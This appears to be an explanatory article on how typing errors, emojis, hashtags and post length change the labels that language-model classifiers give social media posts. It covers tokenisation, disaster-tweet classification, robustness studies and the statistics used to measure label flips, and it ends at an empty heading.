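# How typing errors, special characters and message length affect language models that classify social media posts

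## Social media posts as input to a classifier

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. On social media, it lets a platform flag hate speech, a company separate praise from complaints, or an emergency service pick requests for help out of thousands of messages about a flood. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, now do much of this classification.

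People write posts quickly, often on phones, for readers who already know the context. Posts therefore contain typing errors, hashtags, emojis and odd punctuation, and they range from three words to several paragraphs. Human readers ignore most of this, but one wrong letter or missing emoji can sometimes change the label a language model assigns, even though the meaning of the post stays the same. Researchers have measured this effect for years, and its size depends a good deal on the model, the kind of error and the kind of text.

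### From post to label

Disaster messages make a good worked example, because researchers share a large labelled set of them. HumAID holds 77,196 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Paid crowd workers sorted them into categories such as "injured or dead people" and "requests or urgent needs". The set remains in use: *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (2026) builds its prompts from the instructions that the original workers received. Take this invented post, whose right label is "requests or urgent needs":

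> @CountyRescue no drinking watr on Mill Road, 3 kids here 🙏 #MillRoadFlood

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, often a small one, trained further on posts with human labels. BERTweet is a common starting point. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained it on 850 million English tweets by hiding words and having the model predict them, which requires no labels. They then added one layer on top and continued training on labelled tweets.

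In such a classifier, a short cleaning program first replaces "@CountyRescue" with a placeholder that stands for any user, and the emoji with its name, "folded hands". It leaves "watr" and the hashtag unchanged. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, the pieces a model reads. BERTweet's tokeniser has a list of 64,000 tokens. Common words are on the list and stay whole. "Watr" probably is not, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments, perhaps "wat" and "r", and splits the hashtag in the same way. It then adds markers for the start and end of the post, turns each token into a number and drops anything beyond a preset length. *#REVAL* (2023) describes these last three steps for BERTweet.

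The network condenses this row of numbers into one vector $h$. The added layer computes a score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training on labelled posts sets the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ and adjusts the network beneath them. Suppose the model scores the post 0.48 for "requests or urgent needs" and 0.41 for "rescue, volunteering or donation effort". The post narrowly gets the right label, but a small shift in $h$ caused by the fragments of "watr" could reverse the order.

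A prompted classifier is a general language model that has not been trained on the task. It receives the label definitions in its instructions and picks one label. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on HumAID. Its prompt begins with an instruction to read the category names and definitions, classify the tweet and reply with only the category name. Nine definitions follow, including "Reports of urgent needs or supplies such as food, water, clothing, money". The tweet comes last, with any mentions, typos and emoji intact. The model's tokeniser splits the whole prompt into tokens, and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

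This set-up is zero-shot, which means the prompt contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds some, for instance three labelled tweets per category. Because the model answers in free text, its answer can fall outside the list of labels. Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) saw this happen several times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*. A fine-tuned classifier can't give an answer outside the list because its last layer has exactly one output per label.

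### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts, of which 10 are requests for help, 30 report damage and 60 are about something else. A confusion table sets the true labels against the labels the classifier chose:

| True label | Chose "request" | Chose "damage" | Chose "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Damage | 0 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 55 | 60 |

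Accuracy is the share of all posts that get the right label, here 4 + 24 + 55 out of 100, or 83%. Precision is the share of posts given a label that actually belong to that class. The classifier labeled six posts "request" and was right about four, so precision for that class is 0.67. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds, here 4 of 10 requests, or 0.40. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.50 for requests. The other two classes have F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.87. Macro F1 is the average over the three classes, 0.73.

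The same typing errors can lower macro F1 much more than accuracy. If they make this classifier label two more requests as "other", accuracy falls from 83% to 81%, but macro F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.66, because F1 for requests drops to 0.29 and counts for a third of the average. Some classes in real data are even rarer. The HumAID training tweets for Cyclone Idai include only 13 about missing or found people, and Ativo and colleagues attribute some of their lowest scores to rare classes like this one.

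Ativo and colleagues tested classifiers on tweets from ten disasters in the HumAID dataset. BERTweet fine-tuned on the full training set scored a macro F1 of 0.678, while zero-shot GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.641. The newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. With only five labelled tweets per class, fine-tuned BERTweet scored 0.423. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on Reddit replies to misinformation, where *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot configuration tested. The best fine-tuned model scored a macro F1 of 0.62. All these scores are modest, and they come from ordinary posts with no deliberately added noise.

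### Kinds of surface noise

"Noise" is the usual word for irregularities in a post's written form, although some of them are very informative. Accidental typing errors, which leave a letter wrong, missing, doubled or out of order, carry almost no information, so an ideal classifier would treat "watr" and "water" the same way.

Deliberate misspellings are harder to dismiss as noise than typing errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), separates intentional from unintentional misspellings and lists several reasons for the intentional ones. Writers stretch a word for emphasis ("soooo good"), mark a dialect or group identity, or swap letters for lookalikes to get a banned word past a filter. Sociolinguists therefore prefer the term "spelling variation", which does not imply a mistake. A stretched vowel is useful evidence for a sentiment classifier,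 but a spelling corrector would remove it. Some tokenisers for tweets shorten longer runs of a repeated letter to three, which preserves the sign of stretching while limiting the number of different forms.

Hashtags, mentions and links vary in how much they tell a classifier about a post. A hashtag often names the topic, and #MillRoadFlood may be the only word in a post that identifies the disaster. A mention mostly identifies an account, but Imran and colleagues noticed that requests for help mention aid organisations and official accounts more often than other disaster tweets do, so a user name can also hint at the label. The address in a link rarely means much by itself, particularly on X (formerly Twitter), which replaces every link with a shortened one.

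Special characters are everything in a post that is not a letter, digit or space, including punctuation, emojis, and the # and @ signs. Of these, emojis carry the most meaning. *FinMoji* (2026), a study of posts on the investors' network StockTwits, reports that a single emoji may sum up the sentiment of a long post. In the same study, however, laughing emojis appeared in posts from both optimistic and pessimistic investors, and more often in the pessimistic ones. A sizeable number of posts also had more than ten emojis, which looks like advertising or spam.

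Posts can also contain characters that readers hardly notice. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes Cyrillic letters that look exactly like Latin ones, bold and italic alphabets meant for mathematics, and invisible characters such as the zero-width joiner, which combines several emojis into one. A word in mathematical bold looks emphasized to a reader, but to a program its characters are different from ordinary letters. Such characters seldom add meaning beyond emphasis, though when someone uses them to disguise a word, that may itself be worth detecting.

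A two-word post may contain no errors and still give a classifier too little information. "Help us" could concern a flood, a football match or a fundraiser. A long post may cover several topics, only one of which matters for the label. According to X's *Counting characters*, a post on X can contain up to 280 characters, with each emoji counting as two and each link as 23. Nguyen and colleagues left out tweets with fewer than 10 or more than 64 words and symbols, so BERTweet's initial training data contained no two-word posts.

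### How noisy real posts are

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tests whether people and programs can spot machine-written tweets. For comparison, it profiles 11,000 human posts from X on eleven contested topics, such as Brexit and abortion, all from before March 2022. The posts average about 140 characters. The reported values are 0.017 for misspellings, 0.071 for hashtags, 0.043 for mentions, 0.026 for links and 0.0074 for emojis.

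The study does not give the unit of these values, but a rate per word fits the hashtag value of 0.071. With words of about four letters, a 140-character post has roughly 25 to 28 words, and so not quite two hashtags. The value cannot be a count per post, because the original collectors found all 1,000 posts on feminism by their hashtags, and those posts alone would bring the average across the 11,000 posts to at least 0.091. A rate per character would mean an implausible ten hashtags in a typical post.

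If the misspelling value uses the same unit, as seems likely, about one word in sixty is misspelled, or slightly under one word for every two posts. The figure comes from a spell-checking program and includes non-standard spellings as well as typos. Such programs tend to flag slang and unfamiliar names and to miss typos that form another word, such as "form" for "from", so the rate of true typing errors could be higher or lower than 1.7%.

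Counting every word that differs from its standard form gives higher numbers. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compiles social media text in which human annotators rewrote all non-standard words, including slang and abbreviations. The annotators changed 6.9% of words in English, 18.0% in German, 28.3% in Dutch and 37.0% in Turkish. These gaps do not only reflect how people write, because annotation rules also differ between the datasets, for example over capital letters. Still, a noise level that suits English tweets may be far too low for other languages.

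The special characters vary even more, and much of the variation comes from how researchers gather and clean their posts. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) presents 1,482 tweets on COVID-19 and immigration, of which only 7% contain a hashtag and 5.1% a mention. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes 11,374 English posts from a fact-checking competition, of which about 18% have hashtags, 15% emojis and 6% links. On StockTwits, the average number of emojis per post was near zero for years but had passed one by mid-2022. Length also varies. The political tweets average 29 tokens and the fact-checking posts more than 90, while most posts in *PolitiSky24* (2025), which come from Bluesky, have fewer than 60 words.

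### The 2020 finding about BERT

People who build classifiers did not always worry about misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment in which errors in up to 40% of the words did little harm to programs that sorted documents by topic. Those programs counted words, and enough words remained intact. The question came up again after Google released BERT, the model whose design BERTweet copies, in 2018. BERT set records on many language tasks, and companies were eager to fine-tune it on their own, much messier text.

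Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, describe a system that screened job applicants over WhatsApp, where many replies contained typing errors. They tested BERT on two standard sets of film reviews, replacing a percentage of the characters, chosen at random, with neighbours on the keyboard in both the training and test text. On the IMDB reviews, F1 for telling positive from negative fell from 0.93 on clean text to 0.79 with 5% of characters changed and 0.62 with 10%. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from reviews, it fell from 0.89 to 0.80 and 0.70 at the same error rates.

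These steep losses came from heavy noise. With four-letter words, changing 5% of characters alters about one word in five, more than ten times the misspelling rate that Dawkins and colleagues seem to have found on X. Even the mildest setting, 2.5% of characters, alters about one word in ten, and F1 there was 0.85 on IMDB and 0.86 on SST-2. The experiment also used film reviews rather than tweets, and its random key slips were less regular than the errors people make. Its lasting contribution was Kumar and colleagues' explanation that the loss came from BERT's tokeniser, which broke misspelled words into fragments with unrelated meanings.

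## How a misspelling changes what the model reads

A wrong letter affects a language model only by changing the tokens, and it can change several at once. Kumar and colleagues suspected this in 2020. Later work has measured how many tokens a typing error changes and traced how a model's layers partly undo the effect.

### How a tokeniser cuts a word

BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, finds the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, cuts that part off and repeats the search on the rest. Pieces that continue a word start with "##". Kumar and colleagues give the example of "communicates", which is not in BERT's vocabulary. The tokeniser splits it into "communicate" and "##s", which preserves the meaning.

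Their misspelled example is "natuee", for "nature". The correct word is a single token. For the misspelled one, the search goes as follows:

1. No entry matches "natuee", "natue" or "natu", so the first piece is "nat".
2. Of the remaining letters, "uee", the longest match is "##ue".
3. The last letter becomes "##e".

Every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that the model learned from the contexts where the token occurred. The typo replaces the vector for "nature" with three vectors for fragments that occur in many unrelated words.

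An error's effect depends a good deal on its position in the word. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), the typo "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", so the informative part of the word stays intact. WordPiece matches from the left, so an error near the start of a word is more likely to prevent a long match.

Most general language models use a different method, byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The tokeniser's training starts from single bytes, which for English means single letters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. A merge can happen only if its two halves are next to each other. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example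 of "young", a single token that becomes "you" and "neg" when someone types "youneg". The stray "e" separates "n" from "g", so the merges that would complete the word can't happen. Both pieces are ordinary tokens, and nothing in the input marks them as coming from a misspelled word.

Byte-pair encoding always splits the same text in the same way, so a common misspelling such as "teh" always becomes the same tokens. If it appeared often in the training data, the model has probably learned what it means. Most experiments use random keystroke errors, which produce misspellings that appear too rarely in training for the model to learn.

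### How many tokens one wrong letter disturbs

*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, a study from Amazon by Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), measures how much noise changes a text's tokens by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one. If a misspelling splits "Nature" from one token into three, the count is three (one replacement and two insertions). Deleting a one-token word counts as one. Across five tokenisers, changing one character required 2.7 to 3.7 token edits on average, and deleting one word required 1.0 to 1.7.

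Tao and colleagues also report that, at a noise rate of 10%, character noise affects six to ten times as many tokens as word deletion. This ratio is larger than the per-edit ratio because it compares 10% of characters with 10% of words, and a text has several times more characters than words. Per edit, a wrong letter affects roughly two to three times as many tokens as a missing word.

The study then asks what this does to a model's output. It covers nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and 18 general language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The texts are English and mostly edited: news, encyclopedia articles, film reviews and sentence pairs. Tao and colleagues applied four kinds of noise at rates from 0 to 50%:

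- replacing characters with random ones
- replacing characters with neighbours on the keyboard
- swapping in the confusions that scanning software makes, such as "rn" for "m"
- deleting whole words.

For the embedding models, quality means agreement with human judgement. People had rated how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation between their ratings and the similarity of the two vectors. The vector $h$ in a fine-tuned classifier plays a similar part, so a test of this kind is relevant to classification, though it measures something else. Tao and colleagues fitted the decline in quality at noise rate $\varepsilon$ with a simple curve:

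$$\frac{\text{quality}(\varepsilon)}{\text{quality}(0)} = A\,e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

Here $k$ is the rate at which quality declines, and $1-A$ is the share of quality that remains however much noise is added. $A$ was about 1 for all nine embedding models, so the formula reduces to approximately $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. The value of $k$ was close to 1.5 for every model under word deletion and ranged from 5.7 to 8.7 under random character replacement.

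| Noise | Quality kept, by the curve | Quality kept, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of words deleted | about 86% | 87–89% |
| 30% of words deleted | about 64% | 63–65% |
| 10% of characters replaced | 42–57% | 51–63% |

The curve fits word deletion well. For character noise, it is only a rough fit and overestimates the loss at this rate, so the measured values are better to use.

Replacing 10% of characters is also very heavy noise, since it damages about a third of four-letter words. Dawkins and colleagues seem to have found that about one word in sixty is misspelled on X. If each of those words contains one wrong letter, about 0.4% of characters are wrong, and the curve then gives 96 to 98% of quality kept. The loss would be uneven, because most posts would lose nothing, while a short post could lose a lot if its one important word were misspelled.

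Models also differ from one another much more under character noise. The nine embedding models stayed within two percentage points of each other when 10% of words were missing, but spread over twelve points when 10% of characters were wrong. Among models that share a tokeniser the spread was much smaller, which suggests that the way a tokeniser cuts damaged words accounts for a good part of it. A further experiment supports this. Tao and colleagues held the share of damaged characters fixed but gathered the damage into longer and longer runs, so that it touched fewer words. The number of disturbed tokens fell by half, and the differences between models shrank from 14.3% to 5.6%. (These percentages are the standard deviation across models divided by their mean.)

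For the 18 general models, the study compared each model's next-token probabilities after the clean text with those after the noisy text. It measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. With 10% of characters replaced, the divergence was between 0.24 and 0.36. As with the embedding models, the general models resembled one another more under word deletion than under character noise, but the contrast was smaller.

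### Testing the explanation with a model that reads letters

If misspellings reduce performance because the tokeniser splits the words differently, a model that reads single characters should lose less performance, since one wrong letter changes only one token. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a character-level model from 2022. They gave it the same further training as three models with ordinary tokenisers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and replaced 10% of the characters. CANINE kept 70% of its performance on clean text, while the other three kept 49 to 55%. When words were missing, all four kept 85 to 90%.

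This is good evidence that re-cutting matters, but it also suggests that re-cutting explains only part of the loss. The ordinary models lost about 47% of their performance on average, while CANINE, a character-level model with no words to re-cut, still lost 30%. By these numbers, roughly a third of the ordinary models' loss depends on the tokeniser. This estimate relies on CANINE alone, which differs from the other models in more than its tokens.

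Another limit Tao and colleagues acknowledge is that a word edit moves the sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit that disturbs the same number of tokens. This makes sense, since a misspelled word keeps traces of the meaning that a deleted word loses. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found something similar in five general models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When they damaged the same share of the input, shuffling the letters inside words did less harm than deleting words or replacing them with function words such as "the".

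Typos can be more or less harmful than missing words, depending on whether the typo rate is measured per character or per word. Getting one in ten characters wrong is much worse than leaving out one in ten words, but misspelling one in ten words seems to be less harmful than leaving them out.

### How later layers put words back together

Models answer correctly on misspelled text more often than one would expect, given that misspellings break words into fragments. All the models here are transformers, which pass the token vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Over several layers, the vector of a fragment can come to represent the whole word.

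Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, observed this in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They took words that are normally one token and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the vector of the intact word. By layer 15, this was true for more than 80% of the words. When they introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure was only about 40%.

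The comparison separates the harm a typo does by splitting a word into pieces from the harm it does by putting wrong letters in those pieces. A model can mostly recover from the splitting, at least in English. Wrong letters are harder to recover from, and this model did so about half as often.

According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), the repair takes two steps in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. Attention carries a weak signal from the first piece of a word to the last, and the feed-forward step combines that signal with the vector already there. To show this, Busigin and Pinter took a word that the model failed to reassemble, such as "error" cut into "err" and "or", and replaced the attention output at its last piece with the output from a word that the model did reassemble, "poor" cut into "po" and "or". The model then tended to reconstruct "poor". This one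 replacement closed 53% of the distance to a full reconstruction.

Some cuts work much better than others. When Busigin and Pinter cut "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued it with words like "technology", as it does for the intact word. When they cut it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". So a cut that looks natural to a person may be the one the model fails on. These experiments used correctly spelled words, whereas a typo combines an awkward cut with wrong letters.

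Context helps models handle misspelled words, and Tsuji and colleagues studied how. They had models name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer. A typo can also split a word into more pieces, so they added a control that split the correctly spelled word into as many pieces as the misspelled one, such as "y" and "oung".

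Tsuji and colleagues then looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward step, that were more active on the typo than on both the clean text and the control. They called the top 0.5% typo neurons. All the models had many of them in the middle layers. Google's Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in the late layers. Earlier research associates the early and late layers with neighbouring tokens and the middle layers with the wider text. Tsuji and colleagues therefore conclude that models repair typos using both nearby letters and the meaning of the whole sentence. Their experiment does not directly test whether the layers divide the work this way.

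Switching these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut accuracy on text with one typo from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons changed almost nothing. But accuracy on clean text fell just as much, from 100% to 84%. The neurons seem to help recognise words in general, a task that typos make harder, so "typo neurons" is perhaps too specific a name. Tsuji and colleagues point out that the method also can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo merely disturbs.

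The results for attention heads, the separate units of the attention step, were less clear. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention widely across the text's tokens. Switching them off hurt the smallest Gemma 2 model more than switching off random heads did, but in the two larger models, switching off random heads did more harm.

### Does a larger model repair more?

In the definition task it did. With one typo in the most important word, the accuracies were:

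| Model family | Smallest model | Middle sizes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 86% | 9B: 93% | 27B: 95% |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 69% | 3B: 90% | 8B: 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3B: 92% | 7B: 92%, 14B: 95% | 32B: 96% |

"B" stands for billions of parameters. Most of the gain comes between the very small models and those of about 8 billion. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, also found that larger models handle damaged text better, though even GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, lost accuracy on text with randomly inserted, deleted and replaced characters.

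Nobody has shown exactly why size helps. Having more layers to join fragments is an unlikely reason, because Busigin and Pinter found that the depth of this process in twelve models depended on how a model encodes word order, not on its size. Larger models may instead need less of the original spelling because they have learned more words and use context better. They may also have more spare capacity. Removing the typo neurons lowered the largest Gemma 2 model's score on misspelled text by only 4 points, compared with 13 for the smallest. Going from one typo to sixteen increased the number of active typo neurons in most smaller models, but not in the largest Gemma and Qwen models.

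On the Amazon data, however, the shift in next-token probabilities under 10% character noise grew with the size of the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion. This is compatible with the definition-task result, because a model's next-token probabilities can shift while its answer to a question stays correct. The definition task is probably the better guide for a prompted classifier that returns only a label. For a system that uses the probabilities themselves, a larger model may be no more robust to typing errors.

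### Other languages and scripts

Models are best at recovering the meaning of split words in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, kept the text the same in 27 languages and changed only how it was split into tokens. Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell the most, by an average of 23.8% compared with normal tokenisation, while Qwen3 8B's fell by 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B's by 9.9%. Scores in English were comparatively stable. They fell more in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many pieces, which suggests that typos do more harm in those languages.

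Typing errors take a different form in Korean, which groups its letters, called jamo, into square blocks, one for each syllable. People type the letters one by one, so errors happen inside a block. For example, the first block of 감기 ("a cold") contains the letters for g, a and m. Leaving out the m produces 가기, a correctly written word meaning "going". Typing the letters in the order ㄱㅁㅏ breaks up the block and produces a string that hardly occurs in normal text.

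In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) put such errors into 35,030 four-choice Korean exam questions. They damaged 5 to 25% of either the syllables or the spaces in a question and left the answers intact. EXAONE and A.X are models from Korean companies, and Qwen3 is a multilingual model from Alibaba. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over the five noise rates.

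| Error | EXAONE 2.4B | EXAONE 7.8B | A.X Light | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Neighbouring key | 39.1 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 46.8 |
| Final consonant missing | 38.9 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Letter doubled | 40.6 | 45.3 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Letters out of order | 38.4 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Space missing | 41.7 | 46.9 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

At the highest noise rate, the most harmful type of error lowered the accuracy of EXAONE 7.8B by 10.0 percentage points and that of Qwen3 4B by 7.0 points. Guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, so EXAONE 7.8B lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The noise was also severe, since damaging 25% of syllables affects more than half of all three-syllable words.

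Larger models were not more robust to these errors. With letters out of order, the larger EXAONE model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, and two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B, showed the same pattern of losses. Exam questions require specialist knowledge as well as reading, so the difference from the definition task may be partly due to the task as well as the script. Lee and Lee recovered some accuracy by having the models reason step by step when a detector flagged a typo.

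Missing spaces did almost no harm, although human readers find them disruptive. Lee and Lee checked their five error types against 729,755 real errors from Korean keyboard and voice input. The types covered 96.2% of the errors, and about half of all the errors involved spaces. A test that uses all five types equally often would therefore overstate the harm of everyday Korean errors.

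## How researchers measure sensitivity

A claim such as "typos lowered this model's score by five points" depends on which errors the study used, how many it added and what it measured. Studies differ on all three, so their results are hard to compare. Researchers also either alter posts themselves or study posts as people wrote them, and this determines whether they can say that the errors caused the wrong labels.

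### Altered posts and untouched posts

A perturbation test classifies the same text before and after a controlled change that should not alter its label. A researcher could correct "watr" to "water" in the invented flood post, change nothing else and compare the two labels. If the labels differ, the spelling caused the difference, as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same text. This conclusion covers only the errors tested, and errors added by a researcher may not resemble the ones people make. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), which adds errors with the keyboard-based generator MulTypo, warns that its texts do not represent naturally occurring writing.

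In an observational study, researchers leave the posts unaltered, count features such as misspellings, hashtags and words in each one, and check whether the classifier is wrong more often when a feature is present. The typing errors are ones people actually made, at the rate they occur, but posts with many typos may differ from other posts in other ways too. For example, people asking for rescue probably type in a hurry. If requests for help are also the hardest posts to classify, misspelled posts will get more wrong labels even from a model unaffected by spelling. Human labels may also be less reliable on garbled posts. Researchers can control for such differences with logistic regression, as they have for disaster tweets, but only for those they measured.

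Researchers could measure the effect of real misspellings by correcting them by hand and comparing how a model classifies the same posts with and without the errors. Most studies add artificial errors to clean text instead, probably because it takes much less work.

A perturbation test alone does not show why a label changed. A typo alters the letters and usually adds tokens, so Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included control groups in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B several versions of the same 500 school maths problems. Accuracy was 69.4% on clean text, 68.6% with filler words such as "um", 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with keyboard slips that added as many tokens as the padding.

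Zhu and colleagues conclude that broken-up words, not length, lower accuracy. This experiment supports that only weakly. Scores on padded problems and problems with keyboard slips differed by ten questions, and problems with swapped letters scored 68.2%, higher than the padded ones. In the paper's main experiment, which used the same model, benchmark and noise rate, swapped letters lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 42.0%. The size of the effect is unsettled because swapped letters lowered accuracy by 28 points in one experiment and one point in the other.

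### What "10% noise" means

A noise rate can be a share of words or a share of characters. If every character has a chance $q$ of being wrong, the chance that a word of $n$ letters contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each character has an independent 10% chance of being changed, a five-letter word has a $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%, chance of containing at least one error. A study that changes one letter in 10% of words therefore uses much milder noise than a study that changes 10% of characters, although both may report "10% noise".

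| Meaning of "10% noise" | Five-letter words damaged | Letters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One letter in 10% of words | 10% | 2% |
| A 10% chance for every character | 41% | 10% |

Kumar et al. and Tao et al. counted characters, while Zhu et al. counted words. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses the chance of a typo in each token. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) set the number of edits per text, from one to four. One edit damages one word in seven in their example "Who was the first governor of Alaska?", but only one in two hundred in a long film review.

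Short posts cause a related problem because some typo programs always damage at least one word, including the one in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta. At a 10% setting, such a program would damage half of the post "Help us". Brittlebench's default is higher, with a 50% chance of a typo in each word, about thirty times the misspelling rate that Dawkins and colleagues seem to have found on X.

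Two studies can also use the same rate but apply different noise, because research groups usually write their own code for it. To address this, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a shared IBM library of 68 kinds of change, each with one fixed definition. Most are deterministic, so the same text, settings and random seed (the number that starts a random generator) always produce the same altered text.

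### Counting the labels that change

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts and gets 800 right. A researcher then adds typos to the posts and classifies them again. Sixty right answers become wrong, 30 wrong answers become right and 20 wrong answers become different wrong answers.

| | Right on noisy text | Wrong on noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong on clean text | 30 | 170 (20 with a new wrong label) |

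Accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, a drop of 3 points. The flip rate counts every changed label, so it is (60 + 30 + 20) out of 1,000, or 11%. A third measure is the share of right answers that turn wrong, which is 60 of 800, or 7.5%. Security researchers call this the attack success rate, and *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports it alongside the accuracy drop.

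The flip rate needs no human labels, so a platform can compute it on its own unlabelled posts. It also reveals changes in individual answers that cancel out in the accuracy figure. Tran replaced words in science questions with easily confused ones, and accuracy barely moved for any model, yet around fifty of each model's answers changed. Such changes matter when a classifier queues requests for help, because a person whose request is dropped due to typos is still harmed if the same typos add someone else's request.

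McNemar's test shows whether the accuracy drop could be luck. It looks only at the posts that went from right to wrong ($b$) or from wrong to right ($c$). If noise did not lower accuracy overall, each of these 90 posts would be as likely to move one way as the other, and about 45 should go each way. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives the usual formula, which here yields

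$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|60-30|-1)^2}{90}\approx 9.3$$

A value this high would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests, so the drop is very probably real. Its size is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5 points.

When $b+c$ is below 25, researchers use an exact version of the test that treats each change as a coin toss. With only 100 posts and the same proportions, the model would newly misclassify 6 posts and newly classify 3 correctly, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about half the time. A small test can therefore easily miss a real drop of 3 points.

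A study that tests several kinds of noise also needs a stricter significance threshold, since one of them may look harmful by chance. *Signs of Struggle* (2025), which compares text classifiers, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With five kinds of noise, the threshold would be 0.01, and the drop in the example would still be statistically significant.

McNemar's test compares how many classifications noise made wrong with how many it corrected, so it does not measure instability. If noise made 45 correct classifications wrong and corrected 45 others, the statistic would be almost zero although 90 classifications had changed. The flip rate includes all changed classifications, even those that noise did not cause. Some models give different answers to identical text, so a careful study classifies the clean posts twice and compares the flip rate under noise with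 the flip rate between the two clean runs.

### Checking that the label survives

A changed label counts as a mistake only if the correct label is still the same after the edit. In the flood post, swapping the two letters of "no" produces "on drinking watr", which removes the request for water, so a classifier that then changes its label is correct.

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare original and altered texts. They expected some changes, mostly to single characters, to be harmless, and 94% of the texts altered in those ways were understandable and kept their meaning. Only 39% of the texts with deleted words, synonym replacements, added negations or shuffled word order still fitted their label, while 12% needed a new label and 49% no longer made sense. Researchers who applied such changes without checking them would count many errors against the model on texts that have no correct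 label.

Later studies use language models to check the altered text, and the results depend on the question the model is given. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 altered exam questions, and it classified only five as having lost information needed for the answer. Three human experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Tran used a stricter test, whether the two versions meant the same, and a Llama model judged that 74% of word-level changes passed. The first question is more relevant to a classifier, because a post can lose some of its meaning and keep its label.

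Neither check makes very heavy noise a fair test. The study of synthetic errors acknowledges that MulTypo's strongest setting may remove the information the task requires. At such rates, a drop in accuracy partly measures how much text the noise destroyed.

### Repeating the test

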